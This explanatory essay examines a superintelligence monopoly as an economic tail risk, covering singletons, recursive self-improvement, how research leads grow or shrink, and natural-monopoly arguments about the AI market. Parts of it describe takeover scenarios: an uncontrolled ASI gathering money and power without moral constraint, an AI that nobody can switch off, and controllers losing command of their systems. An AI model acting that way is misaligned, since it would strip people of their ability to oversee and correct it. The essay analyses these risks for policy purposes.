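# Superintelligence monopoly as a tail risk for economic policy

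## What a superintelligence monopoly would be, and how it differs from ordinary technological disruption

A superintelligence monopoly is a hypothetical situation in which one artificial superintelligence, or one group that controls it, holds dominant economic and political power. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have discussed versions of it since the early 2000s, and a few economists have since taken it up as a tail risk, meaning an outcome with a low estimated probability and very large harm. The scenario can involve two more familiar worries, that AI will take people's jobs and that AI will escape human control. The concentration of power distinguishes it from both, because a single party decides what the most capable AI does and nobody else can refuse.

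### The terms

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2022) uses a version of this definition from a 1998 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's definition includes original scientific work, sound judgement and dealing with other people, so a program that proves theorems better than any mathematician does not qualify if it cannot negotiate or run an organisation.

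The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, uses a somewhat lower threshold. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point when the leading models perform as well as any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and ASI as the point when they exceed any human. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, write that such machines would be cheap, could substitute for almost all human labour, including scientific research, and might raise economic growth rates by several orders of magnitude.

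People disagree about how close this is. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He was describing forthcoming models, and his company is trying to build them, so his statement is better evidence of what developers expect than of when superintelligence will arrive.

In economics, a monopoly is a market with one seller, who can raise prices without a rival undercutting them but is still subject to the law. A superintelligence monopoly is broader because its product is cognitive work, which goes into nearly everything else people make and sell, and because its holder has political power as well as market power. A company that was the sole supplier of advanced AI and still paid its taxes and obeyed the courts would be a serious problem for competition authorities, but it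 would not yet be a superintelligence monopoly in this sense.

The "tail" in tail risk refers to the thin ends of a probability distribution, which represent rare and extreme outcomes. The probability of something that has never happened cannot be calculated from past frequencies, so it is a judgement, and it can change quickly. Carvalho treats extraordinary consequences from AI as a possibility to entertain "however unlikely", and a few lines later calls it "increasingly likely" that AI will grow more capable and set off political and economic feedbacks with very bad outcomes.

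### Where the idea comes from

The most abstract version of the idea is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop, or even a moral code that enough people enforced on one another.

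Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, since it could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent states may be unable to solve. He also thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one, so by his estimate singletons in general are not a tail risk. The concern for economic policy is a harmful kind he described in passing, in which a state, an elite group or an individual gains a decisive technological lead, for instance in superintelligence, and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or to appropriate enormous amounts of resources.

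Bostrom feared a bad singleton more than a bad state for a reason close to an economist's argument for competition. When one country adopts a ruinous system, others overtake it or intervene, some of its people emigrate, and foreign techniques and examples filter in. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so none of these correctives operates. Bostrom thought it might last forever with good enough surveillance and security technology.

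In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor could hold such an advantage for a time without using it. If the actor did use it and shut everyone else out, a singleton might follow. The usual historical illustration is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949, but it is a doubtful one because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and industry to the German invasion.

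Not everyone who uses the concept regards it purely as a danger. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest that it could make sense to prefer development paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, because that actor could then stabilise the world if coordination were about to fail catastrophically. The appeal of this idea depends a good deal on who the actor is.

Economists came to the subject later. Naudé lists the singleton among the topics that economists neglect. He uses the word more narrowly than Bostrom, to mean a single ASI that dominates the planet and might destroy civilisation on purpose or by accident. In 2022 he called the prospect "still science fiction", but he thought economists should work on it anyway.

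Carvalho's paper is the one that explicitly treats AI-driven concentration as a tail risk. He opens with an animated film in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States. He suggests that the yogurt stands for the economic and political elite that AI could bring to power, though he supposes most viewers will take it for AI itself. His bad outcome needs only human-level AI and human elites, so someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still accept the argument. In this outcome, AGI concentrates the global economy in a few companies, democratic institutions break because elites no longer depend on the population, and human productivity collapses as people stop investing in skills that machines have made worthless. He notes that only the economic concentration depends on the leading AI companies being protected from competitors. If advanced AI turns out to be cheap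 to develop and run, that danger shrinks but the other two remain.

### Three kinds of controller

The controller is whoever decides what the dominant AI does. It could be a firm, a small group within a firm, a government, or the ASI itself, and each would face different obstacles.

A superintelligence monopoly held by a firm is closest to the everyday meaning of monopoly. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation focused on global problems, interviewed Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought about a scenario in which an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) puts one company's system far ahead of the others, and its executives come to dominate the United States and eventually the world. A few executives can control a company even if it has many shareholders. Michelotti (2025) points out in *Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era* that most of the big technology companies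 are publicly traded, yet leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg keep outsized voting power through the ownership structures they have set up.

A company is also subject to a government. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) assigns most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government and much less to those that involve only company leaders, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. nonplus describes these estimates as largely gut feeling. The routes with the largest estimates are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company.

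In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* (2026), the economist Kaushik Basu compares a government monopoly on superintelligence with nuclear weapons. The only time anyone used atomic bombs in war, one country had a monopoly on them, and restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and others had acquired them. This suggests that a single holder of a decisive technology is more dangerous than several. But the comparison rests on one episode at the end of a world war, when many other factors also favoured using the bomb, so it illustrates the point without proving it.

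Bostrom's book popularized the case of an ASI that no human controls. He compares humanity's position to that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Carvalho explains that an AI system with a goal and permission to set its own subgoals may discover that money and power help with almost any goal and begin to accumulate them without moral constraint. It could do this without malice. Economic policy has the least influence over this case because taxes, antitrust suits and ownership rules all act on people who can lose money or go to prison.

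The boundaries between these cases may blur in practice. Carvalho expects the leading AI companies to become public-private partnerships inside the security state, which would make it hard to say whether the firm or the government was in control. Executives who let an ASI run everything could also find that they had stopped controlling it some time ago. All three cases still involve a controller of some kind, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which human influence erodes bit by bit without anyone needing to seize power.

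### What "dominant" would mean

Political theorists usually define power as the ability to get one's way. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining it as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. This definition is sensible, but power in this sense is hard to observe. A government would need something it could measure to tell whether a monopoly was forming, and there are three candidates.

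The easiest measure of a company's dominance is its share of world output. At present no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. A company that earned a tenth would therefore have more than ten times the share of any company today. There is no agreed threshold for dominance. The right measure of output is value added (roughly, wages plus profits), because sales figures count the same goods again at each stage of production.

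Output is still an imperfect guide. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred soldiers, helped by many local allies and the diseases the Spaniards carried. Carvalho gives the similar example of the samurai, who after the Meiji restoration had the finest swords ever made but were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles. A second measure is therefore the ability to block rivals, meaning how long a competitor would need to match the controller's best system and whether the controller can lengthen that time at will. The United States leads China by many counts. Carvalho cites 61 notable machine learning models against 15 in 2023, and $335 billion of private AI investment against $104 billion between 2013 and 2023. But this lead has not given the United States the power to block rivals, since in December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model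 that by his account matched the leading American ones.

The remaining measure is immunity from law. A company is immune if it can defy a tax demand or a court order. John D. Rockefeller could not defy the 1911 order to break up Standard Oil. A government is immune if elections, judges and a constitution can no longer remove or restrain its leaders, and an ASI is immune if no one can switch it off.

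The full scenario requires high values on all three of these measures at once. The measures can vary independently, and most of the other combinations are familiar. For example, a company that produces 3% of world output and obeys the law is a very large company, and a government that ignores its own courts but faces capable rivals abroad is an ordinary dictatorship.

### Compared with mechanisation and the internet

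New technologies have displaced workers and enriched the technologies' owners before, and societies have mostly withstood the disruption. The table compares two earlier cases with a superintelligence monopoly. Its last column describes the monopoly scenario in its full form and is not a forecast.

| | Mechanisation | The internet | Superintelligence monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do displaced workers find other work? | Yes, but after long hardship for many | Mostly | Not at comparable pay, if AI does the new jobs too |
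| Do entrants erode the leader's profit? | Usually | In some markets; a few platforms have stayed on top | No, the controller keeps rivals behind |
| Can the state still tax and regulate the winner? | Yes | Yes, though mobile capital makes it harder | Only if the controller agrees |
| Do the losers keep political leverage? | Yes, as workers, soldiers and voters | Yes, chiefly as voters and workers | Little, once nobody needs their labour |
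| Can society reverse the outcome? | In part, through labour law and the welfare state | In part, through competition law and regulation | Perhaps never |

Mechanisation was rougher than its entries suggest. Carvalho quotes figures showing that between 1700 and 1840 the share of British men working in agriculture fell from 61.2% to 28.6%, while the share in industry rose from 18.5% to 47.3%. People did find other work, but they often lived in slums, and handloom weavers saw their trade disappear. Carvalho argues that industrialisation avoided catastrophe partly because states, fearing revolution, extended the vote and built welfare systems. If he is right, the good outcome depended on the losers having some leverage. Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), an essay that launched a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, argues more generally that political power has always needed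 the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that automation could remove that need.

Carvalho lists four features that he thinks distinguish AI from earlier waves of automation, and each relates to a different part of the table.

- AI automates cognitive tasks. Industrial machines took over manual tasks that humans were never especially good at, and people moved up to work that required intelligence. If machines compete there too, Carvalho suspects, there may be no higher rung to climb to.

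- It is a general-purpose technology. A power loom weaves. An AI system near human level could take on a very wide range of tasks, so that a single product becomes an input to most industries, with more scope for market power than any earlier machine gave its owner.

- It scales globally. Customers can reach a model through the cloud or download it anywhere, so distance does not protect local suppliers, and a few companies in Silicon Valley and China could end up controlling a large part of what Carvalho calls the world's cognitive labour force.

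- It matters to national security all the time. Factories mattered in this way mainly during major wars, when governments took charge of them and Henry Ford went from making cars to making bombers. AI has obvious military uses in peacetime and might discover new weapons, which gives governments a standing reason to draw close to the leading companies instead of regulating them at arm's length.

Each of these features has some precedent in earlier technologies. Computers have been taking over clerical and mathematical work for decades, electricity was general-purpose, search engines and social networks scaled worldwide, and nuclear technology has been a matter of national security since its invention. None of these technologies produced a monopoly of world power, so Carvalho's argument has to rest on the combination of features and on the degree to which superintelligence would have each one.

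Roger Myerson, a Nobel laureate in economics, reaches a related conclusion in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He divides jobs by what happened to them in the Covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home because they received information and sent decisions and documents over the internet, while "caretakers" had to be physically present. The motors of the 19th century replaced muscle, but electric communication made human brains more useful. Literate middle-class jobs in large organisations expanded greatly in the 20th century, which may have helped democracy to spread. AI can replace the networkers, and Myerson expects this to result in larger organisations directed by fewer people.

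There is a reasonable case that AI will affect the economy much as earlier technologies did. Myerson reports that economists have long held that the gains from new technology exceed the losses, and that jobs lost in one sector reappear in others as wages adjust. (He adds that theory also allows wages to settle lower, and that the winners may never compensate the losers.) Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose 2023 history *Power and Progress* is Carvalho's starting point, expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to cause mass joblessness. Their expectation depended on how capable they thought AI would become, and it grows less plausible with each kind of work that AI learns to do well. Still, Carvalho grants that technological progress could slow, leaving AI with an ordinary, partly negative effect like that of earlier automation. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists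 "not much" first among the possible results of building AGI. In that scenario, bottlenecks limit its impact, competitors soon catch up, real-world effects arrive slowly, and governments adapt without much difficulty.

Much of this dispute is about employment, which may be the wrong thing to focus on. In Myerson's account, the displaced networkers find work as caretakers. The labour market could therefore appear to adjust much as it did before, even as these workers lost their part in running the organisations that allocate the world's resources. The changes that the table lists for taxation, leverage and reversibility could come well before the change in jobs.

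For a company to gain a superintelligence monopoly, several things must happen. It must gain a lead in AI research, and that lead must grow, most plausibly because its AI systems take over designing their successors. Rivals must fail to copy the result, so that the best AI has one supplier. Control must then spread from AI to the rest of the economy, as other businesses come to depend on the supplier or lose out to it. That economic dominance must turn into political power before governments, competitors or the public stop it, and the company must be able to keep its position and choose to use it at everyone else's expense. Some controllers would need fewer steps. A state that built the ASI itself would already have political power, and an ASI outside human control might not need to win customers.

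## How a small lead in AI research could grow instead of shrinking

A technological lead usually shrinks because the leader has to find out by trial and error what works, while its rivals can study its products, hire its staff and avoid its mistakes. In the superintelligence monopoly scenario, the lead grows instead. The usual explanation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. The developer with the best AI would also have the best researchers, so its lead could widen.

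The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than every human at intellectual activities could design better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Much of the recent work by economists is about whether it would necessarily follow.

### How the loop works

A model's capability depends largely on how much computing power ("compute") its developer spends on training and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires. By one simple measure, the training that it takes to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.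 Human researchers found most of those savings. The loop begins when AI systems start to find them:

1. An AI system takes over part of the research, such as writing code, running experiments or choosing which experiments to run.
2. The developer finds improvements faster, so its algorithmic efficiency rises.
3. With the same chips, it trains a more capable successor and can also run more copies of it.
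4. The successor does more of the research, or does it better, and the cycle repeats.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then pasted in short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that write and edit whole files. Later stages of automation could be very fast because AI systems can be copied. Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (28 September 2026) estimates that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

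Some versions of the loop are much slower than others. In Toby Ord's examples in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the loop takes seconds when an AI rewrites the software wrapped around it, months when it improves the training process, and decades when it requires a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes the software loop, which needs no new factories, as the classic scenario.

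People use the term recursive self-improvement in different ways. A note by two of Cunningham's co-authors, published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), lists three: any feedback from AI to AI research, only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and only research without humans. In the first sense, it has been happening for years, but whether leads will grow depends on how strong the feedback is.

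### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path and one is L months behind the other. If some measure of capability, such as algorithmic efficiency, doubles every T months, the leader's level is always 2^(L/T) times the follower's. For a lead of four months, the ratio is about 1.26 when the doubling time is twelve months, 2 when it is four months, and 16 when it is one month.

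The ratio between leader and follower stays constant as long as the doubling time does. If progress speeds up for everyone, the ratio widens even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, estimates that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows more than tenfold a year. At tenfold growth, it doubles about every 3.6 months, so a four-month lead currently gives the leader slightly more than twice the follower's effective compute. Part of that growth comes from buying chips. Algorithmic efficiency alone roughly triples each year, so a four-month lead in it is a factor of about 1.4.

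A lead shrinks if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently harder to find. For example, if A grows with the square of time, a developer with a four-month lead is ahead by a factor of 1.56 after twenty months but only 1.09 after a hundred, because four months is by then a much smaller share of the time elapsed.

The opposite case is accelerating growth, commonly modeled as dA/dt = cA^(1+e), where c and e are positive constants. Doubling A then more than doubles the speed of progress, and A rises to infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. If the leader has s months left until its singularity, a follower L months behind has s + L months left, and the ratio of the leader's A to the follower's is ((s + L)/s)^(1/e). The table shows how this ratio changes for a lead of four months.

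| Time left to the leader's singularity | Ratio if e = 1 | Ratio if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| 12 months | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 5 | 25 |
| 3 days | 41 | about 1,700 |

Two years before the singularity, the two companies would look nearly equal. Most of the gap between them opens at the end, when there is little time left to respond.

These ratios depend on the choice of measure. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. A ratio of 16 on one scale can be a difference of a few points on another. When A measures efficiency, a ratio of 16 means that the leading developer can run 16 times as much AI labour of the same quality as a rival with the same number of chips. Whether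 that is enough to dominate others depends on what the labour can do.

### Why no real process follows the formula to the end

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. A hyperbola may fit part of the path well and then stop fitting, as an exponential does with the growth of a population. Ord adds to the analysis the length of the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time. In the differential equation, feedback is continuous, but a developer has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one.

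To reach a singularity, the developer would have to complete infinitely many of these cycles in a finite time. In a toy model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, AI researchers run on computers and also make computers faster. The first doubling of speed might take two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. But if any step in the cycle has a minimum duration, infinitely many cycles would take infinitely long, and there would be no singularity, however much each cycle adds. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, since experiments and training runs take time.

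He finds it plausible that an explosion would instead pass through phases. Growth would accelerate as machines replaced humans in AI research, settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time could get no shorter, and finally flatten as capability approached a limit. That limit might be set by the available data or hardware, the design of neural networks, or the nature of intelligence itself.

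While growth accelerated, the ratio between leader and follower would widen. It would level off at 2^(L/T), where L is the length of the lead and T is the fastest doubling time anyone could reach. For a four-month lead, that ratio is 16 if the doubling time is one month and 256 if it is two weeks. As the leader neared the ceiling, the follower would keep climbing and the ratio would fall back towards one. The exception is if the two had different ceilings, for instance because one had far more hardware. Growth alone would therefore give the leader a large but temporary advantage. To turn it into a lasting monopoly, the leader would have to use that time to stop its rivals from catching up.

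### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Company figures suggest that AI is quickly taking over more of AI research. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies have an interest in reporting impressive numbers, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

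Cunningham and colleagues collect other indicators. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Researchers there guessed that Claude made them about four times as productive, and technical workers in a METR survey guessed 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and a 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. Lines of code are an input to research, so a company can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries.

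METR has tested AI systems on discoveries more directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over the course of the contest, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the program and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The agent can contribute to frontier research on its own, but so far it has taken the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easier improvements. If that pattern holds, AI will bring bursts of progress that soon run out.

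Cunningham and colleagues judge whether the feedback sustains itself by multiplying three quantities: the return to research (how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort), the extra research effort that a more capable AI provides, and the extra capability that better algorithms provide. If the product exceeds one, progress accelerates even when the developer adds no people or chips. They set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

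They estimate that productivity has actually risen about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, and a fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen about ninefold. Since the fourfold figure is probably too high, they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating under its own power.

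This result is reassuring but fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still grows threefold, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But the threshold could also be higher, because research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average over a period when the effect was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

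*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen at a later stage, once AI did the research. In Ord's explanation of such models, the amount of AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency, so every gain in efficiency enlarges the research workforce without any new chips. But researchers duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles their output, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Growth explodes if the larger workforce more than makes up for both effects. In this model, that happens if the return to research exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is 1, exactly at the threshold.

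The evidence is borderline, so it cannot settle the question, and well-informed people read it differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. Its report describes some observers who think fully automated AI research is on the way and others who see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

The GovAI paper presents a more alarming view. Its authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months or less, and that such an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. They also grant that it might not happen. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές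 ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, they list hardware limits, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns as possible obstacles, and the industry authors signed in a personal capacity. Scientists at the leading companies know the most about how their research is changing, but they also work for the firms that an explosion would make powerful. The paper is compatible with Cunningham's calculation, which describes the feedback so far rather than what full automation might do.

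An intelligence explosion could occur without giving the leader a monopoly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the economy. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and much of mathematics, so a leader's systems might improve rapidly at software while remaining mediocre at running a factory or negotiating. Research itself could also slow down if training depends on two components and AI speeds up only one, because the other would soon take up nearly all the compute. Some components have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

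### The leads that developers have now

Publicly known leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. From February 2024 to June 2026, the top place on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. If an early lead were already compounding, one developer should have become steadily harder to displace.

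That record is weaker evidence about the future than it looks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When this number is above one, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. In this model, a developer can cross the threshold before acceleration becomes visible, just as an epidemic can be growing while cases are still few. Rapid progress can also occur below the threshold, so a few months of fast releases would not prove that an intelligence explosion had begun.

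Outsiders may also misjudge a lead because they can only measure models they have access to. A developer uses a new model internally while testing it and preparing it for release, and may never release it. Suppose one company releases its models six months after they first become useful to its researchers, and a rival releases its models after one month. If their public models are equally good, observers would see a tie even though the first company is five months ahead.

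There is some indirect evidence of such a gap at OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI was around $150 in early July 2026 and rose to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began to release Astra in early September, so if he is right, its researchers had it for more than a month before customers did. That gap is modest, but at a doubling time of one month it would amount to more than a factor of two.

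The more AI sped up AI research, the more reason developers would have to hold their models back. Chips used to serve customers are unavailable for research, and each public release gives rivals something to study. A developer that believed it was near self-sustaining acceleration might earn more in the long run by keeping its best model to itself. Its rivals could be doing the same, so the leading developer might not know it was ahead.

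### What could slow the leader down

Several forces could keep a lead from growing, but each one narrows the gap only if it slows the leader more than the followers.

Compute is the most important bottleneck. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so adding a million of them would help little if they spent their time waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. The leader would hit this bottleneck first, giving followers time to narrow the gap. But nobody knows how far clever researchers can compensate for scarce experiments, and the one attempt to measure this that Cunningham and colleagues discuss was inconclusive. Compute can also reinforce a lead, because a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips. A general shortage may therefore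 hurt the followers most. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, which slows American developers but not their foreign rivals.

When researchers change employers, they take their knowledge with them, which helps rivals catch up. Much of its value lies in knowing what not to try. In METR's interviews about the NanoGPT contest, contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so a new hire who knows which idea worked saves a rival a great deal of effort. If AI systems made most of the discoveries, departing researchers would help rivals less, because fewer people would understand the discoveries and those who left could not take the systems with them.

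Rivals can match a released product quickly and cheaply by copying it, but they cannot query a model that never leaves its developer's data centre. Staff moves and copying have probably done much to keep leads short so far, but both depend on conditions that a successful intelligence explosion would remove.

A rival could erase the leader's advantage in models by stealing the weights, the numbers that training produces. The thief would have the leader's system at once but would still need chips to run it. Because AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, a thief with a quarter of the leader's compute could run only a quarter as many AI researchers and might soon start to fall behind again. The GovAI paper suggests requiring AI research to take place in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. This would help contain dangerous systems and keep them from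 criminals, but it would also protect the leader's advantage, and rival states might resort to sabotage instead of theft.

The last thing that could shrink the lead is the leader's decision to pause. If a developer with a four-month lead stops research for two months while its rival carries on, its lead falls to two months. When capability doubles every twelve months, this reduces its advantage from a factor of 1.26 to 1.12, which a cautious company might accept. When capability doubles every month, the advantage falls from 16 to 4. A leader therefore loses the most advantage by pausing during an intelligence explosion, when there is the most reason to pause. If both developers paused, the leader would keep its full lead. Delaying a model's release does not slow the feedback loop if the company's researchers keep using the model.

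## Whether the market for AI tends towards a single supplier

A developer that leads in AI research has a monopoly only if its customers cannot get something nearly as good elsewhere. If three or four companies sell comparable systems, the market is an oligopoly. Oligopolists can often keep prices well above cost, but if one refuses a customer, the customer can go to another, and none of them can decide alone what AI does. Much of the evidence cited for monopoly in AI is evidence for oligopoly. The argument that competition will end with one supplier usually rests on the idea of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could.

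### The cost condition

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can meet all the demand at a lower cost than two firms could, however they divided it. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib dispute that AI meets this condition. They illustrate the condition with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste. If someone built it anyway, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of building their factory.

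An AI developer pays for training once and for inference (running the model) every time a customer uses it. Suppose training costs $1 billion, a query costs a tenth of a cent, and customers make 5 trillion queries a year. One firm could serve them all for $6 billion. Two firms with half the customers each would need to train a model each, so together they would spend $7 billion. The table shows the industry's total cost when training is less or more expensive, with inference always at $5 billion.

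| Cost of training one model | One firm | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | $5.1 billion | $5.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| $1 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | $9 billion |
| $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | $45 billion |

Supply by a single firm is cheapest in every row. As long as the cost per query is constant, any training cost satisfies the condition, so the condition is a poor guide to how many firms will survive. That number depends on how large the training cost is compared with what customers will pay. If they pay $13 billion a year, eight firms could each train a $1 billion model and break even, provided that competition did not lower prices. If training costs $10 billion, even a single firm would lose money.

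### The case for concentration

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania applied this reasoning to AI in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). By Goldstein and Salib's account, he expected the average computing cost of a query to keep falling as usage grew, because each new query spreads the cost of training more thinly. Training has also become more expensive. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and forecasters expected the cost of the largest runs to reach about $1 billion. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* argues that AI will concentrate economic power because only the best-financed companies can train a frontier model, whereas students could start Facebook in a college dormitory.

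Narechania's other argument is that the developer of the first product on the market can collect data from users before any competitor and use it to improve the product, which attracts more users. This is a network effect, like the one that makes a social network more useful as more people join. It could favour a single supplier even if training were cheap, because the largest developer would have the best product.

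*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, argued that the chip makers and cloud companies that AI developers depend on may be monopolists too. Developers without their own data centres have to rent computing power from cloud companies, several of which have built or invested in AI models themselves. A developer with a rich cloud partner can get chips and capital that an independent rival cannot.

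The economist Piyush Akimitsu considers Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) the most rigorous economic study of the model market. According to Akimitsu's summary in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it finds that economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent give the market a structural tendency towards concentration. An economy of scope is a saving from making several products together. For example, one general-purpose model can write code, translate and draft contracts, so its developer does not need to train a separate model for each. A tendency towards concentration is a weaker claim than natural monopoly, because a market that settled at three suppliers would also satisfy it.

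Narechania's article and his paper with Sitaraman came before two large changes in the industry. In late 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, and DeepSeek released V3, a cheap open-weight rival to the leading American models. Korinek and Vipra's study also predates these changes in substance, since it circulated as a working paper in 2024 before a journal published it. Goldstein and Salib say that every earlier analysis they list predates the changes, but one of the papers on their list dates from October 2025.

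### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in recent years. In 2017 Google was the obvious candidate for a monopoly. It had plenty of money and computers, and it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. This is good evidence that an early advantage in money and data was not decisive, at least while the underlying research was public.

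They then compare the cost of training with the size of the market. They put the cost of a frontier training run at around $1 billion, OpenAI's yearly spending on inference at around $5 billion, and its 2025 revenue at over $13 billion. A training cost of that size does not prevent other firms from entering a market that large. They add that a second ping-pong factory may make sense once the first is at full capacity.

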